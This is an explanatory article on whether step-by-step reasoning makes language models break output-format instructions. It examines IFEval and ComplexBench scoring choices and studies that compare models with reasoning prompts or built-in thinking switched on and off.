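# Chain-of-thought prompting and violations of output-format instructions in language models

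## Step-by-step reasoning, format instructions and how violations are counted

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting means prompting a language model to reason step by step before it answers. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google named the method in 2022, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their prompts contained worked examples with the steps written out, while later prompts often contain only an instruction to write out the steps. A model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text so far, so a step already written down can inform the next one. CoT prompting improves performance most clearly on mathematical and symbolic problems.

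Many requests to a language model include format instructions, such as using only JSON, avoiding commas, or ending with an exact sentence. A program that reads the output may accept nothing else. Several studies have found that models break these instructions more often when they reason first. This seems odd, because leaving out commas looks much easier than solving an algebra problem. How big the problem appears depends on what a study counts as a violation and which part of the output it checks.

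### Where the reasoning goes

The reasoning trace is the text of the model's reasoning, and the final answer is the part of the output meant for the user or program, excluding the trace. Under CoT prompting, both appear in the same visible output. For example, in *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) told models to put their thinking after the label "THINK:" and their official answer after "ANSWER:". Only these labels separate the trace from the answer, and a prompt that just says "think step by step" doesn't provide any.

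Built-in thinking is a mode, learned in training, in which a model writes its reasoning in a separate block before the answer. Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, puts this reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, and software can cut the output at the closing marker. Users can switch the mode off. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) compared Qwen3 with thinking on and off, using the same weights and task prompts. A CoT experiment cannot keep the prompt identical, because the request to reason changes its wording.

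### Fixed and open-ended instructions

A format instruction is an explicit requirement on the form of the output. It is fixed if so few output forms satisfy it that one added element can break it. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a cover letter had to end with exactly "Call me at" and a given phone number. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answering without reasoning, failed because it put a full stop after the number.

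An open-ended instruction, such as "Write with a funny tone", leaves the form and often the content largely to the model. No program can settle whether a text complies with it, and two readers may well disagree.

Instructions that a program can easily check differ in how much they restrict the output. An extra paragraph of explanation can only help a response satisfy "write in more than 400 words", but it would violate "JSON only". Benchmarks tend to combine both kinds of instruction into one score.

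### One instruction, four outputs

Suppose a program asks for the capital of France and adds: "Return only a JSON object with the key answer." JSON is a plain-text notation for data in named fields, and real software contains instructions much like this one. LangChain's *JSON_FORMAT_INSTRUCTIONS*, a ready-made prompt text in a popular library for building on language models, forbids both added text and code fences. Here are four outputs a model might give:

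1. Compliant: `{"answer": "Paris"}`
2. Sentence first: a line reading "The capital of France is Paris." and, on the next line, the same object.
3. Extra key: `{"answer": "Paris", "reason": "It is the seat of government."}`
4. Code fence: the compliant object with a line of three backticks above it and another below, the usual way to mark code in a chat window.

All four outputs give the right city, but whether they pass depends on the checker. The simplest checker runs a standard JSON parser on the whole output. A looser one tries the parser again after dropping the first line, the last line or both. A third searches the output for a JSON object and checks it against a schema, a formal list of permitted fields, which here allows only `answer`. The strictest applies the same schema to the whole output.

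| Output | Parser, whole output | Parser, lines dropped | Object extracted, then schema | Schema, whole output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Sentence first | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Extra key | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Code fence | fail | pass | pass | fail |

Only the last column enforces the instruction as worded. Small details move the other results around. If the sentence and the object share a line, dropping the first line deletes the object too, and the second checker fails the output. A schema that merely requires `answer` lets the extra key through, because JSON schemas permit additional fields unless their author rules them out. The toolkit described in NVIDIA's *Scoring* offers extraction and schema validation as two separate functions, so the choice falls to whoever writes the test. (Constrained decoding, which blocks format-breaking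 tokens during generation, attacks the problem from the other end.)

### IFEval

Much of the evidence on reasoning and format comes from one benchmark, IFEval. Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) and designed it so that a simple program could decide whether an output complies. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three instructions drawn from 25 checkable types. Some types are fixed in the sense above: the entire output in JSON, no commas, no capital letters, or an exact closing phrase with nothing after it. Others set a minimum number of words or highlighted sections. A few concern wording more than form, such as a keyword to include or a letter to use a certain number of times, so an IFEval score covers somewhat more than format. The score does not measure overall quality, since none of the 25 checks tests whether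 the answer is true.

To build the prompts, Zhou and colleagues attached randomly chosen instructions to base requests such as "write an essay". They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, then edited the results by hand. Prompts of the same type also vary. Some of the JSON requests explicitly allow a code fence, so the fourth output above would break some real instructions and satisfy others.

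Strict scoring checks the output as written. Zhou and colleagues saw that this would fail some outputs on technicalities. For example, a model asked to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" might print the sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold text would prevent an exact match. They therefore added loose scoring, which checks eight versions of the output: the original, plus every combination of removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line. An instruction counts as followed if any version passes, so an opening line such as "Sure, here it is:" need not cause a failure. Loose scoring also misses some real violations, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, since removing a line can bring an overlong text under its word limit. And because each instruction is scored separately, an output can pass two instructions even when no single version satisfies both.

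There are also two ways to add up the results. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions followed, whichever prompt they came from. Take four prompts with one, two, two and three instructions, eight in all:

- The first asks for JSON only, and the output opens with a chatty line. Strict scoring fails it; loose scoring passes it.
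- The second and third outputs follow both of their instructions.
- The fourth follows two of its three instructions but has a comma in the middle of the text, where commas are forbidden. Both kinds of scoring fail that instruction.

The same outputs then score from 50% to 87.5%, depending on how accuracy is measured. Strict accuracy is 2 of 4 prompts (50%) and 6 of 8 instructions (75%). Loose accuracy is 3 of 4 prompts (75%) and 7 of 8 instructions (87.5%).

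Real scores also differ in this way depending on how violations are counted. In Zhou and colleagues' original test, GPT-4 scored 76.89% on prompt-level strict accuracy and 85.37% on instruction-level loose accuracy. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 43.07% and 59.11%. These gaps of about 8 and 16 percentage points could easily obscure a modest effect of reasoning.

Papers report different accuracy measures for IFEval. Li and colleagues use instruction-level loose accuracy, while Senthil Kumar reports strict accuracy at both the prompt and instruction levels, so their numbers are not directly comparable. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives only prompt-level strict accuracy in its main text, and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data* (2026) averages all four measures, strict and loose at both levels. An "IFEval score" with no measure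 specified could be any of these. The benchmark is still in use, for example in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), which reports it alongside IFBench, a newer and harder test with 58 types of constraint.

### ComplexBench

IFEval's instructions mostly sit side by side. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, wanted instructions whose parts depend on one another, and wrote ComplexBench by hand for that purpose. It has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 scoring questions, each answerable with yes or no. The questions cover format and vocabulary, but also tone, topic, factual accuracy and plain helpfulness, so its scores are a long way from a pure measure of format. The parts of an instruction combine in four ways:

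- And: several requirements hold at once, such as a summary in bullet points and within 100 words.
- Chain: tasks come in order, such as giving the year of the *Mona Lisa*, then its background, then its influence.
- Selection: a condition picks the task, such as describing a painting in English if it shows an animal and otherwise in Chinese.
- Nested: one of these structures sits inside another.

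A program alone cannot judge all this, so the procedure also uses a language model. Where a rule can settle a question, the model extracts the relevant passage and a program checks it. The model judges the other questions itself. On a sample of 200 instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge, this procedure agreed with human annotators on 95.36% of the questions that a rule could settle and 86.28% of the others. Its verdicts therefore differ from a human's on about one in seven of the more open questions, which adds noise that IFEval avoids by using fixed programs.

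The scoring also follows the dependencies. If r(q) is 1 when the output satisfies question q and 0 when it does not, the final mark for q is

r′(q) = r(q) × r(p₁) × … × r(pₖ),

where p₁ to pₖ are the questions that q depends on. In a Chain, every question about a later task depends on those about the task before it. In a Selection, every question about the chosen branch depends on the model having chosen the right one. The benchmark score is the sum of the final marks divided by the number of questions.

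Suppose a Chain has two questions on its first task and three on its second, and the model misses only one of the first two. It would score 4 out of 5 if each question were marked independently. Under the dependency rule, the three later answers also fail, so it scores 1 out of 5. One early format violation can therefore lower the score as much as four separate ones, so a drop in a ComplexBench score doesn't show how many violations occurred.

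### Which text the checker reads

When an output includes a reasoning trace, these rules can be applied to the whole output or only to the final answer, and under CoT prompting that choice alone can decide the result. If a model writes three sentences of reasoning and then a perfect JSON object, it has violated "return only a JSON object" under whole-output scoring but complied if only the text after the "ANSWER:" label is scored. Under whole-output scoring, nearly every model that follows the instruction to reason will violate the JSON-only instruction, because the two contradict each other. Such a failure reveals very little about whether the model can control the format of an answer. Loose scoring seldom changes the result, since it removes at most one line from each end of the output and a reasoning trace is usually longer.

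Scoring the reasoning trace along with the answer lowers scores on some format instructions but not others. Bans and upper limits become harder to satisfy because the trace adds commas, capital letters and words. Minimums become easier to meet, since a trace can repeat a required keyword. Rules about the last sentence are hardly affected because the trace comes before the answer.

Senthil Kumar's procedure is clean on this point. He removed the thinking block and passed only the final answer to the official IFEval checker.

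Li and colleagues are less clear about which text they scored. They write that they assessed performance on the model's answer, but one of their worked examples doesn't fit that description. The prompt asks for a haiku about a yacht, in Italian only, with at least four uses of the letter n and no commas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its thinking mode, wrote three lines of Italian without a comma. Li and colleagues mark the "no commas" rule as broken because there are commas in the reasoning, yet they mark the Italian-only rule as satisfied even though the reasoning is in English. The haiku alone should have passed both rules, and the full text should presumably have failed both. It is unclear how many of the failures in their totals arose this way. In another example, an advertisement with the same ban on commas, the comma that breaks the rule is in the final answer.

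Evaluation software is increasingly scoring only the answer. EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.9.1 Release Notes* (2025) announced an option to strip reasoning from outputs in a widely used testing toolkit, and NVIDIA's *Reasoning Cleanup* describes a similar step before scoring. TorchRL, PyTorch's training library, goes further in its IFEval set-up by telling the model in advance that only the content of the answer block counts.

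Stripping the reasoning trace can also fail. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, ran five reasoning models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per output. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of each model's outputs never reached the closing marker, so there was no finished answer to separate from the trace. The rule for locating the answer mattered even more, and changing it changed which model came first. In one output from Qwen3-32B, a rule that looked for an exact phrase found nothing, while a more flexible one picked up an answer from inside the thinking block.

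Reasoning can continue after the closing marker. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn’t Stop Reasoning*, studied methods that save computation by inserting the marker before the model has finished its trace, and found that the models did not always switch cleanly to answering. Removing the text up to the marker leaves any later reasoning in place, so the checker receives it as part of the final answer.

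## Benchmark tests of the same model with and without a step-by-step prompt

Li and colleagues tested directly whether reasoning harms format compliance by giving models each request in IFEval and ComplexBench twice, once unchanged and once inside a prompt that tells the model to think first. They set the temperature to 0, so that a model always picks the most likely token and chance contributes little to any difference between the two runs. Their preprint gives scores for 14 models. The smallest is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the strongest include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The conference version covers more than 20 models and again reports that scores drop consistently on both benchmarks when models are told to think first.

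### Thirteen models down, one up

The CoT prompt wraps each benchmark request in a template with instructions to "carefully think step by step about the constraints and conditions in the instruction", put this thinking after the label "THINK:" and give the official answer after "ANSWER:". The model is therefore asked to reason about the same rules that the benchmark scores, so a reader might well expect the template to help.

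On IFEval, 13 of the 14 models scored lower with a step-by-step prompt. Three of the results show how much the effect varied. The scores are instruction-level loose accuracy, in percent.

| Model | Request alone | With CoT prompt | Change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 59.0 | −16.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | −0.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 53.0 | 56.4 | +3.4 |

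Claude's 0.4-point drop is a net loss of fewer than ten instructions on a benchmark of IFEval's size, and noise could produce that even at temperature 0. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) ran one counting test five times on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0. At the sequence lengths common to all five runs, the runs agreed on whether the answer was right only 83% of the time.

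Llama 3 8B, however, lost at least 87 instructions net, far too many to be explained by noise of this kind. Mixtral had the lowest starting score of the three models but gained, so the harm does not simply shrink as models get better.

The drops on ComplexBench are weaker evidence about format because that benchmark also scores tone, topic and accuracy, and failing one early question can mean failing several later ones. Most of the evidence on format instructions specifically is in the IFEval results.

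### Four cases from Claude 3.7 Sonnet

To explain the scores, Li and colleagues read the cases for all 541 IFEval prompts and more than 1,000 ComplexBench instructions. They describe two patterns in which reasoning helped the model, either to produce a required structure, such as valid JSON, or to match an exact wording. In two other patterns reasoning hurt, either because the model planned the content and neglected a simple mechanical rule, or because it added content that was meant to help but broke a rule.

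The paper includes one IFEval case for each of the four patterns. Each case compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning-enabled variant, so it illustrates built-in thinking rather than the CoT prompt used for the results in the table. The cases are still the best examples of what the categories mean in practice. The accompanying explanations don't always match the printed texts, so they are worth checking against each other.

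The user asked for a fashion company name in double angle brackets and wanted the request repeated before the response. Without thinking, Claude opened with an offer to help and paraphrased the request instead of repeating it. With thinking, it followed both rules. Li and colleagues say the trace worked as a checklist that kept Claude from missing a requirement. But the printed trace lists only the brackets and doesn't mention repeating the request, the rule on which the two responses differed. Claude also settled on the name "Cipher" in the trace but proposed "Thread" in its answer.

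In the exact-wording example, a cover letter had to end with a phone number and no other words after it. The letter Claude wrote without thinking failed because a full stop followed the number, while the one it wrote with thinking ended on the last digit and passed. According to Li and colleagues, Claude had worked out in advance that even standard punctuation had to go. But in the printed trace, Claude only rules out a signature and closing phrases such as "Sincerely", which the failed letter had also left out, and never mentions a full stop. Reasoning may have helped in some way that the trace doesn't show. The difference between passing and failing is also very small here, since a full stop is not a word and many human readers would have passed both letters.

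The user asked for a half-page hotel advertisement without commas, and for Claude to repeat "the exact entire request above" first. In the reply without thinking, Claude repeated the request only as far as the ban on commas and passed. In the reply with thinking, it also copied the next sentence, which begins "Before saying anything or giving your answer, please", and failed because of the comma after "answer". That was the only comma in the reply. Claude left commas out of everything it composed itself, even where ordinary English needs them, as in the bullet point "Filter by amenities location and ratings".

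Li and colleagues classify this case as neglect of simple rules. It looks more like the other harmful pattern, an unneeded addition, because the model noted both demands and the tension between them in its trace before answering, then copied one sentence too many. Their own correction supports this reading. When they reused the output as an example answer in one of their attempted remedies, they made it comply by deleting only the copied sentence.

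The finished Italian haiku satisfies every constraint, as Li and colleagues acknowledge in their commentary. The commas they count against it are all in the reasoning trace. They present it as a case of reasoning adding helpful material that breaks a rule, but the added material is the reasoning itself.

Only one printed case of harm therefore has a violation in its final answer, and that case is narrow. A single example per pattern also can't show how common each pattern is, and these examples come from a model whose IFEval score barely changed under the CoT prompt. A case from Llama 3 8B, where the prompt lowered the score by 16 points, would have been more informative.

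The traces are poor explanations of the results, too. In both successes the decisive detail is missing from the trace, and in the advertisement Claude wrote the rule down and then broke it. It would be a mistake to conclude from these cases that a model follows a rule because it has mentioned it. (Li and colleagues also have a measure of attention to the words of the instruction, which is a separate line of evidence.)

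### Did the checker read the reasoning?

The haiku is a reason for some doubt about every score in the table. If the checker sometimes evaluated the trace, part of the measured drop comes from commas and English words that no user would treat as part of the answer. The printed cases give some evidence about whether it did.

The rule about repeating the request gives the best evidence of whether the trace was scored. A response passes this IFEval rule only if the scored text begins with the request. Claude's thinking version passed in both the fashion case and the advertisement. With the trace included, both texts would have begun with "I need to" and failed. Loose scoring would not have changed that in the fashion case, because it removes only one line from the top and that trace runs to several paragraphs. The checker must therefore have scored only the answer in these two cases. The cover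 letter doesn't show whether the trace was scored, because its rule concerns only the end of the text.

The example answers that Li and colleagues wrote for their remedy also suggest that the reasoning trace does not count toward the format constraints. They revised these answers by hand to satisfy every constraint. Yet one answer to a request for only a JSON block has a line of English thinking above the JSON, and the corrected advertisement has two commas in its thinking. Both answers would break their rules if the trace counted.

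The scores themselves make widespread contamination unlikely, at least for Claude. An English trace at the top of the output would break at least seven of IFEval's 25 types of instruction:

- JSON only
- no commas
- all lower case
- all capitals
- another language only
- the whole response in quotation marks
- the request repeated first

If the checker had read the trace in every case, nearly all instructions of these types would have failed, and Claude could hardly have reached 90.2%. The haiku result more likely reflects an error in one or a few cases than the general method.

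It remains unclear how much of the fall in small models' scores comes from the scoring method. Scoring just the text after "ANSWER:" works only if the model writes that label. If it writes "Final answer:" instead, or omits the label, the scoring program has to treat the whole output as the answer or record that there is none. Either choice can produce failures that have little to do with the instructions being tested, such as avoiding commas or writing JSON. Models with a few billion parameters are the most likely to omit the label, so this could account for some of Llama 3 8B's 16.2-point fall.

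Errors of this sort would mostly exaggerate the harm from reasoning, because a reasoning trace left in the scored text breaks bans and upper limits more often than it helps the text reach a minimum. Their effect would be easy to measure by scoring each output twice, with and without the trace. Reporting the share of outputs without a usable label would be enough for a first estimate.

### The prompt has a format of its own

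Even if the extraction worked perfectly, the two conditions would differ in more than the presence of reasoning, because the CoT prompt contains its own format instructions.

When a user asks for JSON only, the complete output cannot comply under this template. The model has to infer that the user's rule applies to the part after "ANSWER:" and that the template governs everything else. People would find this easy, but a small model may not. If it then puts a sentence of explanation after the label, it has mixed up two sets of instructions, which is a different fault from losing track of a rule while reasoning.

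The hotel advertisement request would be even harder to follow inside the template. The user wants the model to repeat the request before saying anything else, but the template requires thinking first. The template also puts its own text above the phrase "entire request above", so a model could reasonably copy some of that text as well.

The order of the text may also matter. The step-by-step template puts the user's request in the middle and ends with an instruction to generate a thinking process and final answer. In the plain condition, the user's own rules often come last. The two conditions therefore differ in text order as well as reasoning, and it is unknown whether the order lowers the score.

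A control prompt that required the labels but not the thinking could separate these effects, but Li and colleagues print no such template. If Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2 to 70 with the labels alone, for example, about a third of its loss would be due to the template. Without that comparison, the table shows the effect of a particular reasoning prompt, but not how much of that effect is due to reasoning.

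Another confound works in the opposite direction. The plain condition doesn't forbid reasoning, so a model may write out steps unprompted. Some benchmark instructions even require it. One ComplexBench problem about a family and its pets asks the model to reason step by step within the answer. Both conditions then contain reasoning, which shrinks the difference between them. A test against outputs with no reasoning might find a bigger effect than Li and colleagues did.

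Comparisons between reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts have a different weakness, which is that the models also differ in training. Among the models tested, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on reasoning traces from its much larger R1 model, while Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to follow instructions. If the distilled model breaks more format rules, the cause may be the trace it writes before answering, or its training may have given it less practice with such rules. Senthil Kumar avoids this problem by switching thinking on and off in the same model.

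### One integer and nothing else

Dai and Fan instead forbade reasoning in the reply, and many models violated the format by writing some anyway.

Dai and Fan mainly tested counting. They showed a model a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a", and asked how many there were. The system message (standing instructions that come before the user's request) ended with "Return only one integer with no words, punctuation, or explanation." They began with one item and lengthened the row until the model no longer gave the exact count most of the time. They tested 205 models, many with built-in thinking both on and off, for a total of 296 configurations.

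The researchers left decoding unconstrained because a grammar that permits only digits would have forced every reply into the required format and hidden the natural failures. They took the last integer in a reply as the model's count, so a reply could give the correct number in the wrong format. Claude Sonnet 5 did this on a row of 55 items, when it said it would count them one by one and then gave 55.

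Of 45,287 replies, 3,887 (8.6%) were something other than a single integer:

| Content of the reply | Replies | Share of all replies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 2,183 | 4.82% | |
| Step-by-step counting or explanation | 1,401 | 3.09% | "Let me count them one by one.", then 55 |
| Leaked reasoning markup | 63 | 0.14% | A "Thinking Process" with a numbered analysis of the request |
| Code or other markup | 61 | 0.13% | The answer in a code fence |
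| Added prose or leaked instructions | 49 | 0.11% | 87, then an invented user name and "No. Try again." |
| Copy of the prompt | 41 | 0.09% | The row of a's |
| Other mixed number formats | 35 | 0.08% | 110.110 |
| Stray punctuation or formatting | 33 | 0.07% | |
| Text without a readable number | 21 | 0.05% | |

Code fences, leaked reasoning and added chat are rare. All rows below the second row add up to 303 replies, or 0.67%. Among replies that contained any text, 82% of the violations were counting or explanation.

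Ten of the 205 models produced 44% of the violations, so the overall rate of 8.6% doesn't represent a typical model. Claude Opus 4.6 alone had 712 violations, in about 35% of its replies. It could count accurately to about 620, so its tests ran much longer than most and its replies have a large effect on the total. MiniMax's M2-her had only 88 violations, but they made up 88% of its replies. The pooled figures also mix configurations with thinking on and off, so they show what models add to an answer but not whether turning thinking on made them add more.

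### Blank replies

Dai and Fan capped each output at 8,192 tokens, and more than half of all violations (2,041) were outputs that hit this cap without a final answer. These violations have little to do with format in the usual sense, because there was no final answer to format. Several of the worst cases came from a single provider that counts thinking tokens against the cap, so a long trace left no room for the answer.

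Raising the token cap does not always prevent such blanks. Dai and Fan retested 16 configurations whose thinking had exhausted the cap, giving them four times the budget, 32,768 tokens. Eight still ran out, some of them on rows of only 40 to 100 items, although writing out such a row once takes just three or four tokens per item. Six now reached a clear limit through wrong answers, and the other two reached the end of the test without a clear limit.

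Dai and Fan classified 697 stored traces from wrong or missing answers. In 140 of them, the model repeatedly checked its count until the token budget ran out, sometimes after finding the correct value and abandoning it. In another 55, the model computed a number that was missing from the visible reply because it stayed in the reasoning or was lost in formatting. The median trace for a correct answer on rows beyond the model's usual limit was about 2,100 tokens long, compared with about 6,400 when the model returned no integer.

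A program that expects one integer cannot use either an empty reply or a paragraph. An evaluation should still count these failures separately, because a shorter reasoning trace or a larger token budget may prevent some empty replies but will not stop a model from adding a code fence.

Some blank answers come from the provider rather than the model. Dai and Fan had to exclude two models because the models' provider returned an error whenever the system message restricted the reply to a bare integer. Both models answered counting questions normally without that restriction. The error came with a status code that signals success, so a test program that checked only the code would have recorded an empty answer and attributed it to the model.

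### Why models show their work when told not to

Apart from the blanks, violations were concentrated on rows longer than the model could count reliably, including in configurations without thinking. Dai and Fan conclude that losing count also disrupts the model's control over the format. The same pattern could also arise because a model that can't produce the number at once starts working it out and, without a separate block for reasoning, writes the steps in its reply, which breaks the format.

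Neither explanation accounts for every case. Qwen3.5-Flash leaked its "Thinking Process" on a row of five items, although it could count reliably to more than 40, so it had not lost count and the question was not hard.

A smaller experiment by Dai and Fan tells more, because it varied the required format and kept the task the same. They asked for the count in one of four forms: a plain integer, English words, four spaced digits with leading zeros (0 1 4 2 for 142), or the last digit alone. Claude Sonnet 5, with thinking off, gave 160 replies in each form. The share that contained the required form and nothing else fell sharply once the form was less familiar:

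| Required form | Replies with nothing added (of 160) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain integer | 159 | 99% |
| English words | 40 | 25% |
| Four spaced digits | 19 | 12% |
| Last digit only | 12 | 8% |

In the other replies, Claude first stated the count as an ordinary integer in a sentence and then converted it, although all four versions of the instructions banned explanation. The added sentence is useful reasoning, since it supplies the integer to be converted. The same model, on the same task, can therefore keep a format almost perfectly or break it nine times in ten, depending on whether the format calls for an extra step. For anyone writing format instructions, the most practical result in the study is probably that the model follows a format much more reliably when it can produce the required form directly than when it has to derive it.

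Claude Sonnet 4.6, also with thinking off, did worse. It wrote out its counting in prose even when the required form was a plain integer. Because this experiment capped outputs at 128 tokens, 400 of its 460 plain-integer replies broke off mid-count. The prose began at between 39 and 65 items, depending on the form. With the main study's cap of 8,192 tokens, the same model counted reliably to 320 or beyond. Tight output limits are a common way to keep a model brief, but the 128-token limit cut off answers without preventing the format violation.

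Gemini 3.7 Flash was the only one of the nine configurations in this experiment with thinking switched on. It followed all four formats, using a median of about 1,800 reasoning tokens. This is weak evidence that models follow formats better when they can write their steps in a separate block, because it comes from a single model from a different company, and several models with thinking off also followed most of the formats.

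Some failures were violations of a sort but involved no added text, so removing text won't fix them. Three of the open models that Dai and Fan ran on their own machines misapplied the spaced-digit format, putting the whole number in the last position from ten items onward (0 0 0 11). One of the three, gpt-oss-20b, also answered 0 at 53 of 70 lengths when asked for the last digit.

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with thinking on and off. With thinking on, the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in how far the models could count was zero. Some individual models could count much further with thinking on, and others much less far. The extra reasoning could be more worthwhile on problems where intermediate steps help more than they do in counting.

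### What can be cut away, and what can't

The additions in both studies differ in where they stand, and that largely decides whether a program can still use the output:

- **Before the answer:** an offer to help, an announced count or a leaked analysis. A program can discard these if it can tell where the answer begins.
- **Around the answer:** a code fence, which is easy to recognise and remove.
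- **After the answer:** the full stop in the cover letter, or the invented user who told the model to try again. A rule that takes the first number would survive the second, but Dai and Fan's rule takes the last, so it would fail if the invented chat contained a number of its own.
- **Inside the answer:** the copied sentence in the advertisement, or "110.110" for 110. Trimming the ends repairs neither of these.

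IFEval's loose scoring accepts only some of the items on this list. It can drop the first and last lines of a response, so a number on its own line inside a code fence would pass, as would an answer after a single opening line such as "Let me count them one by one." Several lines of counting would still fail, as would a misplaced full stop or a comma in the middle of the text.

Li and colleagues report all their drops in loose accuracy. If reasoning makes a model more likely to introduce its answer, strict scoring would show a larger drop, and software that accepts only the exact format would be affected by all of it. The loose scores are closer to what a developer would see if their program already strips code fences and opening lines.

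## Switching built-in thinking on and off in the same model

Senthil Kumar avoided most of the problems with a CoT template by leaving the prompt unchanged. He gave all 541 IFEval prompts to five Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and ran each model once with built-in thinking on and once with it off. Thinking lowered every model's overall score, by at most about 3.5 percentage points. With thinking on, the models did better on some kinds of instruction and clearly worse on others.

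### What the switch changes

Software switches thinking on or off through the chat template, the text it wraps around a user's message before the model reads it. With thinking on, the model starts its reply by writing a reasoning trace. With thinking off, the template starts the reply with an empty thinking block, so the model continues as if the trace were already complete.

The model therefore has no labels to copy and no extra instructions to reconcile with the user's, and the user's text stays in the same place. Added labels, extra instructions or moved text could each have lowered scores in Li and colleagues' test. The switch also rules out differences between separately trained models, which can be mistaken for an effect of reasoning. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) gives an example involving a conversational trait it calls "warm restraint". Reasoning models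 scored far below separate chat models on this trait. But when the researchers switched reasoning on and off in 11 models, none scored significantly worse with reasoning on, and three scored significantly better.

The two modes can be trained differently even though they share the same weights. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba taught one model both behaviours. The team filtered the model's own outputs to get the thinking examples, and separately curated non-thinking examples for tasks that included instruction following. When the team first combined the modes in the 32B model, both scored 78.4% on IFEval. After another round of training, which rewarded instruction following among other things, the scores were 85.0% with thinking and 83.2% without. The difference between the modes thus depends partly on how the developer trained them, so another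 developer's switch might behave differently.

A model can still write out its reasoning with thinking switched off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens on a set of competition mathematics problems with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with it on. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for visible reasoning steps in the replies of six models, three of them from the Qwen3 family. With thinking off, they appeared in about 5% of replies to yes/no questions, 46% of replies to multiple-choice questions and nearly all replies to mathematics problems without answer options.

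Many IFEval prompts ask for a piece of writing, which leaves less to work out, so models may leak less reasoning into their replies when thinking is off. Lei and colleagues didn't test this. Any reasoning in those replies would make the "on" and "off" conditions more alike and hide part of the effect of thinking.

### A net loss of 19 prompts, and 109 changed results

The scores below are prompt-level strict accuracy. The last two columns give the share of all prompts whose result changed when thinking was on.

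| Model | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) | Change (pp) | Fail to pass (%) | Pass to fail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | −3.52 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01 | 70.61 | −2.40 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | −1.30 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52 | 75.97 | −0.55 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16 | 73.94 | −2.22 | 4.6 | 6.8 |

Of the 541 prompts, Qwen3-1.7B passed 45 (8.3%) only with thinking on and 64 (11.8%) only with thinking off. Turning thinking on therefore lowered the number of passes from 338 to 319, a net loss of 19 prompts, or 3.5% of the set. These totals don't show that the result changed on 109 prompts, about one in five.

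The net losses are weak evidence of overall harm. If thinking were as likely to repair an answer as to spoil it, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 64 would occur by chance about once in twelve tries. The evidence is weaker at each of the other four sizes, and at 14B the net loss is only three prompts. Harm is plausible because all five models had a net loss, but they come from one family and answered the same prompts, so their results are far from independent.

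Senthil Kumar repeated the comparison with two other random seeds, and every overall difference kept its direction. This adds little evidence that the results are reliable, because he used greedy decoding (temperature 0), where the seed has almost no effect on the output.

Some of the 109 changes may have little to do with reasoning. A different opening to the reply can alter the first few words the model writes, and every later word depends on those. A control run with an irrelevant change to the input, such as a different greeting in the system message, would show how many results change even when thinking is not switched.

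### Planning, precision and neutral

Senthil Kumar compared pass rates with thinking on and off for each of IFEval's 25 instruction types, then grouped the types after seeing the results. He called the types on which thinking consistently lowered the pass rate precision constraints. Planning constraints were those whose pass rate rose or held steady and that also required counting or coordination across the whole answer. He classified the rest as neutral.

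| Group | Instruction types |
|---|---|
| Planning (5) | Total number of words; frequency of a letter; minimum number of highlighted sections; number of placeholders; number of paragraphs with a set first word in one of them |
| Precision (9) | All capitals; all lower case; no commas; whole answer in quotation marks; exact closing phrase; request repeated first; two separate responses; postscript; required language |
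| Neutral (11) | JSON; forbidden words; required keywords; keyword frequency; title; number of paragraphs; number of sentences; number of bullet points; number of sections; choice from fixed options; frequency of words in capitals |

Across the five Qwen3 models, thinking raised the pass rate by 5.3 points for planning constraints and 0.6 points for neutral ones, and lowered it by 8.5 points for precision constraints. The overall score fell because the precision loss was larger than the planning gain and covered nine constraint types, compared with five for planning.

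These Qwen3 figures can't confirm the grouping, because the grouping came from them. Sorting 25 instruction types by their results will produce a group that shows a loss, even if thinking has no real effect. Results for individual types also vary considerably by chance. IFEval contains 834 instructions, about 33 per type, so one changed answer typically moves a type's pass rate in one model by 3 points. Requiring a consistent loss across model sizes filters out some of this noise, but a proper test needs other models.

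The group names also don't fully match how the instructions are sorted. Counting sentences, paragraphs or bullet points requires attention to the whole answer, as counting words does, yet all three are neutral. The ban on commas is in the precision group, but the ban on certain words is neutral, even though a single violation breaks either one. A reader could not reliably predict from the description of a new instruction, such as "use no semicolons", whether thinking would help.

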